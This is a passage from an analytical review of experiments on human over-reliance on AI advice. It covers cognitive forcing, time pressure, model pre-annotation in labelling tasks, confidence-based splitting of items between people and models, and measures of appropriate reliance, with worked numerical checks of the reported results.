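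Under time pressure, participants earned about 1.08 points per minute with advice first and 0.83 with advice after. But points per minute, like bits per second, rewards copying. Someone who copied every recommendation in five seconds would earn 8.4 points per minute.

### People who over-rely consistently

Some people over-relied more than others, and this difference was fairly stable. The researchers split participants into two equal groups by how much they over-relied, and a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. The published test statistics imply that just under 70% of people stayed in the same group, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

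Only the people who over-relied less were more accurate than both the AI alone and people without AI. The way the groups were defined partly explains this, since people who copy fewer bad recommendations will tend to score higher. However, most of the pattern remained when the researchers formed the groups from the first half of the shift and measured accuracy in the second. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed condition under time pressure, over-reliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came after.

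The paper also reports that over-reliers were faster, but the statistics cannot be right if they are ordinary correlations. It gives r = −0.04 with p = 0.0008 under pressure and r = −0.02 with p < 0.0001 without it, each with 136 degrees of freedom (df). The p-value of an ordinary correlation comes from

t = r · √(df / (1 − r²))

This gives t = −0.47 and t = −0.23, with p-values of about 0.64 and 0.82. The published p-values would require correlations of about −0.28 and −0.32 or stronger. In the personality results, the published p-values are instead too large for the correlations. For neuroticism, the paper reports r = −0.28 with p = 0.07, but a correlation of that size would give p of about 0.001. The printed numbers may be regression slopes, whose size depends on the units of measurement. The link between speed and over-reliance may well be real, but its strength is unknown.

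In a follow-up study, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), participants solved the same kind of puzzle under time pressure, and some puzzles were probes with a deliberately wrong recommendation. Two well-chosen probes were enough to predict with over 90% accuracy who would over-rely on the AI in later puzzles. This is surprisingly accurate, since ten minutes of ordinary behaviour in the earlier experiment predicted the next ten much less well. In annotation, a probe could be an item with a known label and a wrong suggestion.

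Over-reliers scored lower on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, and felt they had put in less effort. Basing the type of assistance on each person's group, the puzzle's difficulty and the AI's uncertainty made over-reliers more accurate. The other participants did about equally well whichever policy the software followed.

### Holding the advice back

Asking for a first answer is one form of cognitive forcing, or designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested substitutes.

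In the forcing designs, participants either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or clicked a button if they wanted to see it. In two ordinary designs, the advice and explanation appeared immediately, and one of these designs also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Another group had no AI. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to replace.

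| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over-reliance | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing significantly reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people were still much less accurate than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right. At those rates, forcing would reduce overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time, as many labelling models are.

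The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who have to wait form their own hypothesis and then compare the advice with it. If so, waiting works for much the same reason as answering first. The researchers did not check what people did during the 30-second wait.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91 for trust, and 3.62 compared with 3.78 for liking), but these differences were not significant. Participants who reported more trust were less accurate when the AI was wrong.

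The paper also concludes that forcing mainly helps people with a high need for cognition. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% in that group and from 50% to 37% in the other, though the second drop was not significant. Both are relative reductions of 26%, so this result is weak evidence that the effect of forcing differs between the groups. On the complete task, including the substitute, only the group with a high need for cognition improved significantly where the AI was wrong.

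Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice among 373 participants, particularly those with a low need for cognition. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to complete the reasoning themselves. In one study, 264 participants looked for shortest paths through networks, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. In these tasks, partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations, which made the advice easier to check, reduced it more.

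### More time with the advice in view

All of Buçinca's forcing designs add time before the advice appears. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead gave people more time while the advice was visible. The extra time was meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

They describe anchoring as giving the advice too much weight. In their model, the odds that a person assigns to one label over another are

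odds = (odds from the facts)^α · (odds from the advice)^β · (prior odds)^γ

A person who weighs everything correctly has exponents of 1, and an anchored person has β above 1. Suppose the facts about a student favour "fail" by 3 to 1, and an AI that is right 70% of the time predicts "pass". The AI's prediction favours "pass" by 7 to 3. With equal prior odds and all exponents at 1, the odds of "pass" are 2.33/3 = 0.78, so the person answers "fail". With β = 2, the odds are 5.44/3 = 1.81, so the person follows the AI.

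In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, to encourage anchoring. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. On eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed with about 10% of the AI's predictions whatever the time limit, so the extra time did not make them more likely to disagree in general.

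Extra time therefore helped even when participants could see the advice. But they had ten facts to read about each student and may not have been able to consider them all in 10 seconds. The reversed predictions also contradicted facts that had led the AI to the right answer, so they were probably easier to spot than ordinary errors.

A second experiment, with 479 people, used the AI's own errors. The AI lacked three facts that participants could see. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per student. Another saw the AI's prediction and had about 18 seconds. Two more groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was below 75% and 10 seconds when it was higher. One of these two groups was also told whether the confidence was "low" or "high". A fifth group had either 10 or 25 seconds, chosen at random.

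| Group | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy where the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 s | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 18 s | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 s or 25 s at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time based on confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

On the low-confidence errors, people who had 25 seconds with the AI's prediction did hardly better than people who had 18, and far worse than people who had 25 seconds without it. Labeling the AI's confidence "low" or "high" significantly improved accuracy on these errors, though not overall. No group saw the label without the matching time limits, so the improvement may have come from the label alone.

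The group whose time limit depended on the AI's confidence had only 10 seconds for high-confidence predictions and agreed with 84% of them, compared with 88% in the group with 18 seconds. This result was also unexpected, because Rastogi and colleagues had assumed that the shorter limit would increase agreement. They suggest that people had come to distrust the AI because they had most time to study its least reliable predictions.

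### Pressure before and after a first answer

When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, a time limit can apply to that first answer or to the decision about whether to change it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied both limits in spatial reasoning and counting tasks. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task. People followed the AI more often when they had more time for the final decision, but they tended to keep their first answers.

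Time pressure made people in the alien experiment more likely to copy bad advice they saw before answering, but in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, pressure after a first answer made people less likely to adopt the advice. People in a hurry may keep whichever answer they already have, which would explain both results. Asking for a first answer and then rushing the revision could replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

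The evidence from medical tasks is less clear. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) measured reliance on AI in pathology on a scale from 0 (no agreement with the AI) to 1 (full agreement). Average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, while self-reported confidence hardly changed. These averages do not show whether the additional reliance was on correct or incorrect advice.

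*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) shows that people under pressure may decide before the advice arrives. Participants judged emergency cases, such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion, and the AI's recommendation appeared at the end of a spoken description. In 103 of 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, and 31 of 102 with an incorrect one, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared, so it could neither mislead them nor correct their mistakes.

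Decisions made with AI can be faster without being worse. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with AI. Inexperienced readers saved 64 seconds, and the share of aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%. They correctly cleared 66% of patients without aneurysms, down from 81%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Very experienced readers saved 36 seconds, and their detection rates hardly changed.

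### Extra time or an independent answer?

Extra time seems to help mainly when people use it to work out their own answer. In *Raising the Stakes*, people facing higher stakes took longer to decide but also tended to accept more wrong advice. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, a longer time limit made almost no difference to low-confidence errors while the prediction was in view.

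People can form an independent judgement even when the advice is already on the screen. In the second alien experiment, participants without timers took about as long when the advice appeared at the start as when it appeared after their first answer, and over-reliance did not differ significantly. The puzzles contained all the information needed to solve them, so people with enough time may have solved them whenever the advice appeared. Requiring a first answer probably matters more when people are in a hurry or would not otherwise try to solve the problem themselves.

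A pause after a first answer can also help. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) studied lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice and rated their trust in the AI after each case. Doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. Participants already had an answer to compare with the advice, so the study does not show that a pause would work as well if people had not answered first.

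None of these experiments kept the total time equal while varying only when the advice appeared, so they cannot fully separate the two effects. The accuracy of an independent answer also depends on the person's knowledge. When Rastogi's AI was wrong with high confidence, people working without it were right only 29.8% of the time, less than half as often as when it was wrong with low confidence.

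## Reviewing labels that a model has already suggested

In ordinary pre-annotation, annotators see the suggested label from the start and are not asked for their own answer first. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how carefully people check such labels when every item has a right answer that they can look up on the same screen.

### Checking emission figures

The 2,784 participants, all online workers, each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which they marked as correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as business travel.) The researchers, not an AI, wrote the figures, and they based the wrong ones on errors that language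 models had made with such reports.

The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, with eight groups:

- Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- For half, the first three figures were all right. For the others, they were all wrong.
- Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

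The results come from the last seven tables, where everyone saw four wrong figures and three right ones. The researchers measured over-reliance as undercorrection, the share of wrong suggestions that an annotator accepts, and under-reliance as overcorrection, the share of right suggestions that an annotator marks as wrong. Together they determine accuracy:

accuracy = [4 × (1 − undercorrection) + 3 × (1 − overcorrection)] / 7

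Average accuracy was about 67%. Accepting every figure would have scored 43% and rejecting every figure 57%, so people clearly did some checking. Neither the first three figures nor the bonus made a measurable difference, though a small bonus for the top 10% may not have seemed worth aiming for.

### Which errors people caught

People caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, which belonged to another year or scope. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the task's rules, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company. Only 21% of people accepted one correct figure, which looked wrong to anyone who did not know that there are two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

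If the four wrong figures were one of each kind (digits, year, scope and rules), these rates imply that undercorrection and overcorrection were both about a third. They also imply that nearly two thirds of all mistakes came from two tables, the one with the rule error and the one about purchased electricity. Most of the mistakes therefore look more like a lack of knowledge than careless acceptance. The experiment cannot confirm this because no group worked without suggestions to show how many people would have chosen the wrong figure on their own.

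### Time spent and errors missed

Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on tables with a right one. They averaged 55 seconds whether their own answer was right or wrong, and the correlation between a person's total time and accuracy was below 0.04. But in a regression that divided participants into four equal groups by total time, more time was associated with higher accuracy and less undercorrection, but also with more overcorrection.

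Both results can be true because seven tables are too few to measure one person's accuracy well. If everyone had a 67% chance of judging each table correctly, their scores would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 18 points. Suppose the slowest quarter of participants were really three points more accurate than the fastest, with the other two quarters evenly spaced between them. The correlation between speed and score would be only about 0.06. But with almost 700 people in each quarter, the three-point difference would be about three times its standard error. A real difference between groups can therefore be useless for judging a single annotator.

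A correlation measures how closely the data follow a straight line, so a few extreme times can weaken it further. Someone who goes to lunch with the task open, for example, is recorded as extremely slow. Dividing people into quarters by time reduces this effect, because such a person is just placed in the slowest quarter. Unlike the correlation, the regression also adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI.

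The nearly equal averages of 54 and 55 seconds compare tables rather than people. Excluding the two hardest tables, those that took longer had slightly lower accuracy. Slower people, however, made fewer mistakes, so an average over all answers mixes two opposite patterns. Half the participants also had to type a value after rejecting a figure, which added time mainly on wrong figures, so their decisions about those figures may have been a little quicker.

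None of this shows that making people slow down would help, because the slower participants chose their own pace and may have been more conscientious.

### Having to type the right value

According to the paper's abstract, requiring corrections reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who had to type a value did mark fewer figures as incorrect and had higher undercorrection. But they also had lower overcorrection, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others (p = 0.028). In the regression, the requirement made no significant difference to accuracy.

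Less engagement is only one possible explanation, because someone who has to supply the right value must search the table for it and may find that the suggested figure was correct.

The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the requirement makes people accept 3 percentage points more of the wrong figures and reject 8 points fewer of the right ones. With four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy rises by 1.7 points. With a model that is right 90% of the time, it rises by 6.9 points, although people still accept more of the model's errors.

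Beck and colleagues recommend that projects worried about missed errors have one group of annotators judge the suggested labels and another correct the rejected ones. This would remove the incentive to accept suggestions, but the second group would probably have to deal with more labels that were already right.

### Attitudes to AI

Some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more figures, including more correct ones, but were more accurate overall. According to the paper, attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors.

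As in the experiment by Pafla and colleagues, suspicion was bound to help because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. It might not help with a model that is usually right. The researchers also did not assign attitudes at random, and more than half of the participants had not taken the survey. Those participants performed much like the people who favoured AI, which suggests that an ordinary group of crowd workers tends to accept suggestions.

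### Themes without a single right answer

Unlike an emission figure, the themes of a conversation are open to reasonable disagreement. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 annotators label excerpts from group discussions held in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. The annotators chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of the vaccine and unmet community needs. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

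One group worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, listed below the text, listed and marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted among the answer options. The researchers repeated the list condition with a second model, Llama 3.1, and with discussions from Boston.

| Discussions | Suggestions | Mean time per excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54 s |
| New York | GPT-4, already highlighted | 66 s |
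| New York | GPT-4, listed | 78 s |
| New York | GPT-4, listed and marked as AI | 79 s |
| New York | Llama 3.1, listed | 91 s |
| Boston | None | 72 s |
| Boston | GPT-4, listed | 84 s |

Every group that saw suggestions was slower, although the researchers had expected them to be faster. Part of the slowdown may come from an extra question, since only these groups had to rate how helpful and accurate the suggestions were after each excerpt. If that took 10 seconds, it would explain most of the 12-second differences for highlighted suggestions in New York and listed ones in Boston, but less than half of the difference for listed suggestions in New York. It cannot explain the 13-second difference between the GPT-4 and Llama groups, because both answered the question. Different people worked in each condition, so some of the variation may be because some groups happened to work faster than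 others. The study therefore found no time saving, but it is weak evidence that suggestions slow people down.

Annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task than those who didn't, but they did no better or worse on test questions. Across all conditions combined, about 12% of people failed these questions. The researchers chose questions whose answers nearly everyone agreed on, so the test would detect only serious misunderstanding.

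Annotators chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had proposed when they couldn't see its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could. The share of proposed themes that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the suggestions were already highlighted. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19, which would have moved it from the rarest to joint second most common in a count of people's own motives for getting vaccinated.

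### Grading a model with its own suggestions

Labels like these often become the answer key for testing models. Schroeder and colleagues measured how much the suggestions affect the grade, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of the model's labels that match the answer key, and recall, the share of the key's labels that the model found. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 and Llama 0.44 when the answer key came from unaided annotators. Each scored 0.79 when the key came from annotators who had seen that model's suggestions. The models' labels were the same in both tests, so the difference in scores came from the answer key.

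This can mislead someone choosing between models. Suppose model A labels 80 of 100 film reviews correctly. Annotators review its labels, accept the 80 right ones and correct 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The resulting answer key contains 10 of A's errors, so A scores 90%. Model B labels 90 reviews correctly, including the 10 on which the key is wrong. Its labels differ from the key on those 10 and on the 10 it got wrong, so it scores 80% and ranks below A despite being more accurate.

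It is harder to tell whether the suggestions made the labels worse. Agreement among unaided annotators was only low or moderate, so their majority vote is not a reliable standard, and they may have overlooked some of the added themes. Even if the suggestions improved the labels, an answer key that a model helped to write would still be unsuitable for grading that model.

High agreement between annotators does not show that pre-annotated labels are correct, because annotators who accept the same suggestion agree with each other whether it is right or wrong. Beck and colleagues point out that studies reporting high-quality labels from pre-annotation often measure quality by agreement, as Lingren and colleagues (2014) did for clinical trial announcements.

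Seeing a model's suggestion does not always shift reviewers' labels towards it. In *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists extracted facts from cancer reports with a language model's draft in view, and also labelled 196 of the reports without it. Chance-corrected agreement differed between the two conditions by an average of only 0.015, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Facts such as a tumour's grade are usually stated in the report, so an expert can check them directly. The pathologists were also co-authors and knew the purpose of the comparison, which may have made them more careful than someone doing routine work.

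### When pre-annotation saves time

An older study of part-of-speech tagging found much larger time savings than the theme experiment would suggest. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) had two people mark the part of speech of every word in English newspaper text, choosing from 36 tags. Tagging ten sentences by hand took one of them about 7.5 minutes and the other 11.5. When they reviewed tags from a program that was 96.4% accurate, both took about 2.5 minutes. Practice cannot explain the saving, because they were timed tagging by hand after the main timed session with suggested tags.

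A rough formula helps to explain why some tasks gain and others do not. Let m be the time it takes to label an item from scratch, v the time it takes to check a suggestion, and p the share of suggestions that are right. If an annotator who finds a wrong suggestion then has to label the item from scratch, the average time is v + (1 − p) · m. Pre-annotation saves time only if

v < p · m

Ten sentences contained about 207 words, so the faster annotator needed 2.2 seconds per word by hand and 0.7 with suggested tags. At those speeds, suggestions would save time even if only a little over a third were right. Annotators could check a suggested tag at a glance, but to produce one they had to recall it from a long list and type it into a plain text editor. Better software would probably reduce the advantage of suggestions.

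Fort and Sagot also found that a program trained on only 50 sentences, with 81.6% accuracy, saved about as much time as the best one. They suggest that once errors are fairly rare, annotators spend most of their time reading. The formula predicts about 3.6 minutes for ten sentences with this program and 2.5 with the best one. Fort and Sagot could have missed this difference, because they timed each annotator on only two sets of ten sentences per program.

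The margin is much smaller in clinical notes. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, asked 18 medical students and graduates to find medical terms in patients' notes and match each to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. Matching a term took a median of 7 seconds from scratch and 5 seconds when the suggested match was right. When the suggestion was wrong, people were about 5 seconds slower than those who started from scratch, as the formula predicts if they checked first and then did the whole job. Suggestions would therefore save time only if more than about 71% were right. In this experiment 81% were right, which saved about 0.7 seconds per term on average.

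In another part of the same study, the software offered ten possible concepts after the annotator had selected a term. This cut the median time from 6 seconds to 3 without reducing the share of terms that people matched correctly, because the list removed most of the search through the vocabulary, which was the slow step. But when the researchers deleted right answers from lists that people expected to contain them, people often settled for a near match. They correctly labelled only 53% of these terms, compared with 76% in the other groups.

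Suggestions can save much less time when annotators label themes in conversation. The annotator has to read the excerpt and consider what it is about either way, and choosing a theme takes only a click. The emission task is similar, because checking a suggested figure means finding it in the table, which is most of the work of extracting it. But Beck's experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show whether they saved time.

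Suggested labels can still speed up a subjective task. *AnnoABSA* (2026) describes a tool for labelling opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. In a small test with eight paired comparisons, a language model's suggestions cut the time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. The paper also cites a 73% reduction reported by Sahitaj and colleagues for labelling propaganda in tweets. These savings are hard to interpret without knowing how many wrong suggestions people accepted.

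Pre-annotation sometimes improves quality rather than speed. *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction* compared a pre-annotation tool called CLEAN with a widely used annotation program. Annotators' F1 was 0.896 with CLEAN and 0.820 with the other program, with no significant difference in time. Part of the improvement may come from the software rather than the suggestions. In contrast, *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* reports that annotators worked faster, with little difference in quality, when a program had already marked personal details in pathology reports. The researchers had first adapted the program to Australian data, and they point out that this preparation is part of the effort pre-annotation requires.

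### Errors that come with the suggestions

In Fort and Sagot's study, the less accurate of the two annotators improved from 94.1% accuracy when tagging by hand to 97.1% when correcting the best program's tags. The more accurate annotator stayed at about 98% with those tags, but fell from 98.1% to 95.8% when correcting tags from a program that was 81.6% accurate. Some of the mistakes were so obvious that the researchers attributed them to lapses in concentration, and both annotators said they had concentrated more when working by hand.

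The kind of error also changed. The more accurate annotator made mostly random mistakes when tagging by hand, but when correcting the best program's tags, tended to repeat its recurring mistake of marking past participles as adjectives. This matters for training data because random errors partly cancel out over many examples, while a model trained on the data learns a consistent error.

Levy and colleagues found that annotators typically left 17% of wrong pre-filled labels unchanged, though one person left 8% and another 58%. The share each person left was not related to how well they did the task without pre-filled labels. Ten annotators accepted "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, as the label for a patient's persistent cough. Flagging suggestions as high or low confidence had no noticeable effect, and annotators said they mostly ignored the flags.

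Suggestions also drew attention away from terms that the software had missed. Annotators with suggestions marked a median of 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for those without. Only three people worked without suggestions, so a better comparison is with each person's own earlier work. The share of such terms marked fell by 12 percentage points among people who now had suggestions and rose by 4 points among the others. Everyone with suggestions believed that the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to find.

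This problem is likely wherever annotators must decide for themselves what needs a label. It would not arise in the emission task or in grammatical tagging, where every item has a suggestion. It differs from undercorrection because there is no wrong label to accept.

### Showing the model's labels second

Levy and colleagues propose withholding the model's suggestions in the first round, then letting a second annotator use them to fill gaps. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators judged what short sentences in 11 languages imply about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. They saw the model's labels only after making their own judgements. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements and a random sample of other labels.

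Judged against the final labels, the annotators in an earlier round of routine annotation had rarely applied a label wrongly, but for most attributes they had missed many of the sentences that deserved one, often about half. The model had identified some of the missed sentences, including an Italian one meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" That share probably exaggerates how much people miss in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the model and the original annotators disagreed.

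The procedure loses most of the time saving in the first round because annotators label every sentence themselves, and Gao and colleagues did not compare its speed with that of ordinary pre-annotation. The model could also still influence the results, since a language model had helped to identify the patterns behind the annotation guidelines and the expert who settled disagreements could see its labels. When an annotator and the model made the same mistake, there was no disagreement to review, so the mistake could be found only through the random checks.

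## Matching reliance to how often the advice is right

Annotators can limit unchecked acceptance by labeling every item before they see the model's label, but they then lose most of the time that pre-annotation could save. Another way is to divide the items by probability score. The software keeps the model's label where the score is high, and people label the rest.

Suppose a calibrated classifier labels 1,000 film reviews, 600 with a confidence of 0.95 and 400 with a confidence of 0.65. It gets 570 of the first group and 260 of the second right, or 830 in total. If people label the 400 instead and are 70% accurate, they get 280 right and the total rises to 850. If they are only 62% accurate, they get 248 right and the total falls to 818. People improve the total only if they are more accurate on those 400 reviews than the classifier, which is 65% accurate on them.

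At 30 seconds per review, the 400 reviews take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Even at 70% accuracy, each of the 20 additional correct labels takes ten minutes of work. Having three people label each review and using the majority label would probably improve accuracy, but it would take ten hours of work. The 30 errors among the other 600 reviews remain because nobody checks those reviews.

### Dividing fact-checks between people and an AI

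Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this kind of division in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct labels.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and reach a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict, and it matched the AI's accuracy fairly well.

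The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In the first round, 475 people recruited online worked without its help and averaged 75.1%. Taking the majority verdict of five or six people per sentence raised this to 80.6% or 84.7% (the paper gives both figures), still below the AI. But on the 280 sentences with a score of 0.62 or less, the AI was right on only 60.5% and people on 71.3%. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy.

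That is about 30 more correct labels than the AI produced alone. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, the 280 sentences needed about 1,540 ratings. People completed 25 ratings per paid hour in the first round, but only 14 in a later round with harder sentences. Each additional correct label therefore took between two and four hours of work.

The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.62 because it worked well on the same sentences, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. A later round with new ratings gave 90.3% at the same threshold, which supports the result for people, but it used the same sentences and AI scores.

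### What to show with the doubtful items

In the second round, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could still help people with sentences where its confidence was low. Ten groups of about 72 people each saw a different part of its output, or none of it. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 low-scoring sentences.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All |
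|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Only the search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts increased over-reliance, with or without the confidence score. The researchers counted over-reliance only where aided raters did worse than unaided raters on the same kind of sentence, so the difficulty of the sentences cannot explain it.

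A verdict shown with only a confidence score also increased over-reliance (p = 0.042), while a verdict alone had no significant effect. This is weak evidence that the score made the difference, because effects of similar size can fall just on either side of the usual significance cut-off. Two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, caused no over-reliance, but overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided raters.

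The best form of help depends on how often the AI is right on the sentences people receive. At the rates in the table, the full reasoning and verdicts would work better than the quotations if the AI were right on more than about 74% of the sentences. But the AI is right much less often than that on the sentences the division sends to people.

Another group saw the quotations and gave enough ratings to form majority verdicts. Combining their verdicts with the AI's raised accuracy to 91.3%. But many of these raters had taken part before, so practice probably explains much of the improvement. In the last round, practised raters reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotations. Showing raters the AI's complete output, including its verdicts and confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

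Offering a bonus equal to the hourly rate to raters who were at least 80% accurate also did not reduce over-reliance on the reasoning and verdicts. A bonus did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

### When a low score does not mean that people do better

Two tests in 2026 covered a wider range of tasks and found much smaller gains from dividing items by score. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on knowledge, long texts and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, and dividing the questions between the model and people raised accuracy to only 69.3%. On a set of questions with especially low scores, the model was right on 37.7% and unaided people on 28.4%. These questions were harder for both, so giving them to people would have lowered accuracy, as in the 62% case above.

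Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy on this set to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came from questions where the model's suggestion was right. On the rest, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which was not significant.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more room for improvement from combining human and model judgements, but gained little of it. They collected 35,613 judgements on tasks such as spotting deceptive messages and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. On the test items, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 67.0% of the time, and the majority vote of three unaided people was right 64.6% of the time. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 79.1% accuracy, but the best rule based on their confidence reached 68.0%.

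One reason is that a model can be consistently wrong. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five on 39 tasks that people got right. Under a rule that accepts consistent answers, people would never review such tasks. An annotation project that divides its items by score therefore also needs people to label a random sample of the high-scoring ones. By reviewing 100 items from the 0.95 group, the project could estimate that group's accuracy to within about four percentage points.

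Help from the model also made people's answers less useful for correcting it. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet had got wrong, compared with 36.7% for people without help. The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned people to these groups at random, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group.

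### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

Over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept includes cases in which they would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, instead proposed a measure with two parts, which compare a person's first answer with the final one:

- relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right
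- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Suppose an AI labels 80 of 100 film reviews correctly. Before seeing its labels, an annotator is right on 60 of those 80 and on 12 of the other 20, for a total of 72. The annotator then switches to the AI's label on 14 of the 20 reviews where only the AI was right, so relative AI reliance is 14/20, or 70%. The annotator also switches on 6 of the 12 reviews where only the annotator was right and keeps the correct label on the other 6, so relative self-reliance is 6/12, or 50%. The final labels are right on 80 reviews, the same number as the AI alone.

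By the usual definition, over-reliance is also 70%, because the annotator's final labels match 14 of the AI's 20 wrong ones. But eight of those 14 were the annotator's own first answers, so only six came from the advice.

An intervention can improve one of these rates and worsen the other. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an image-classification experiment with 126 people, explanations shown with confidence scores improved self-reliance but reduced reliance on good advice. A combined figure can also improve even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people correctly overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a significant difference.

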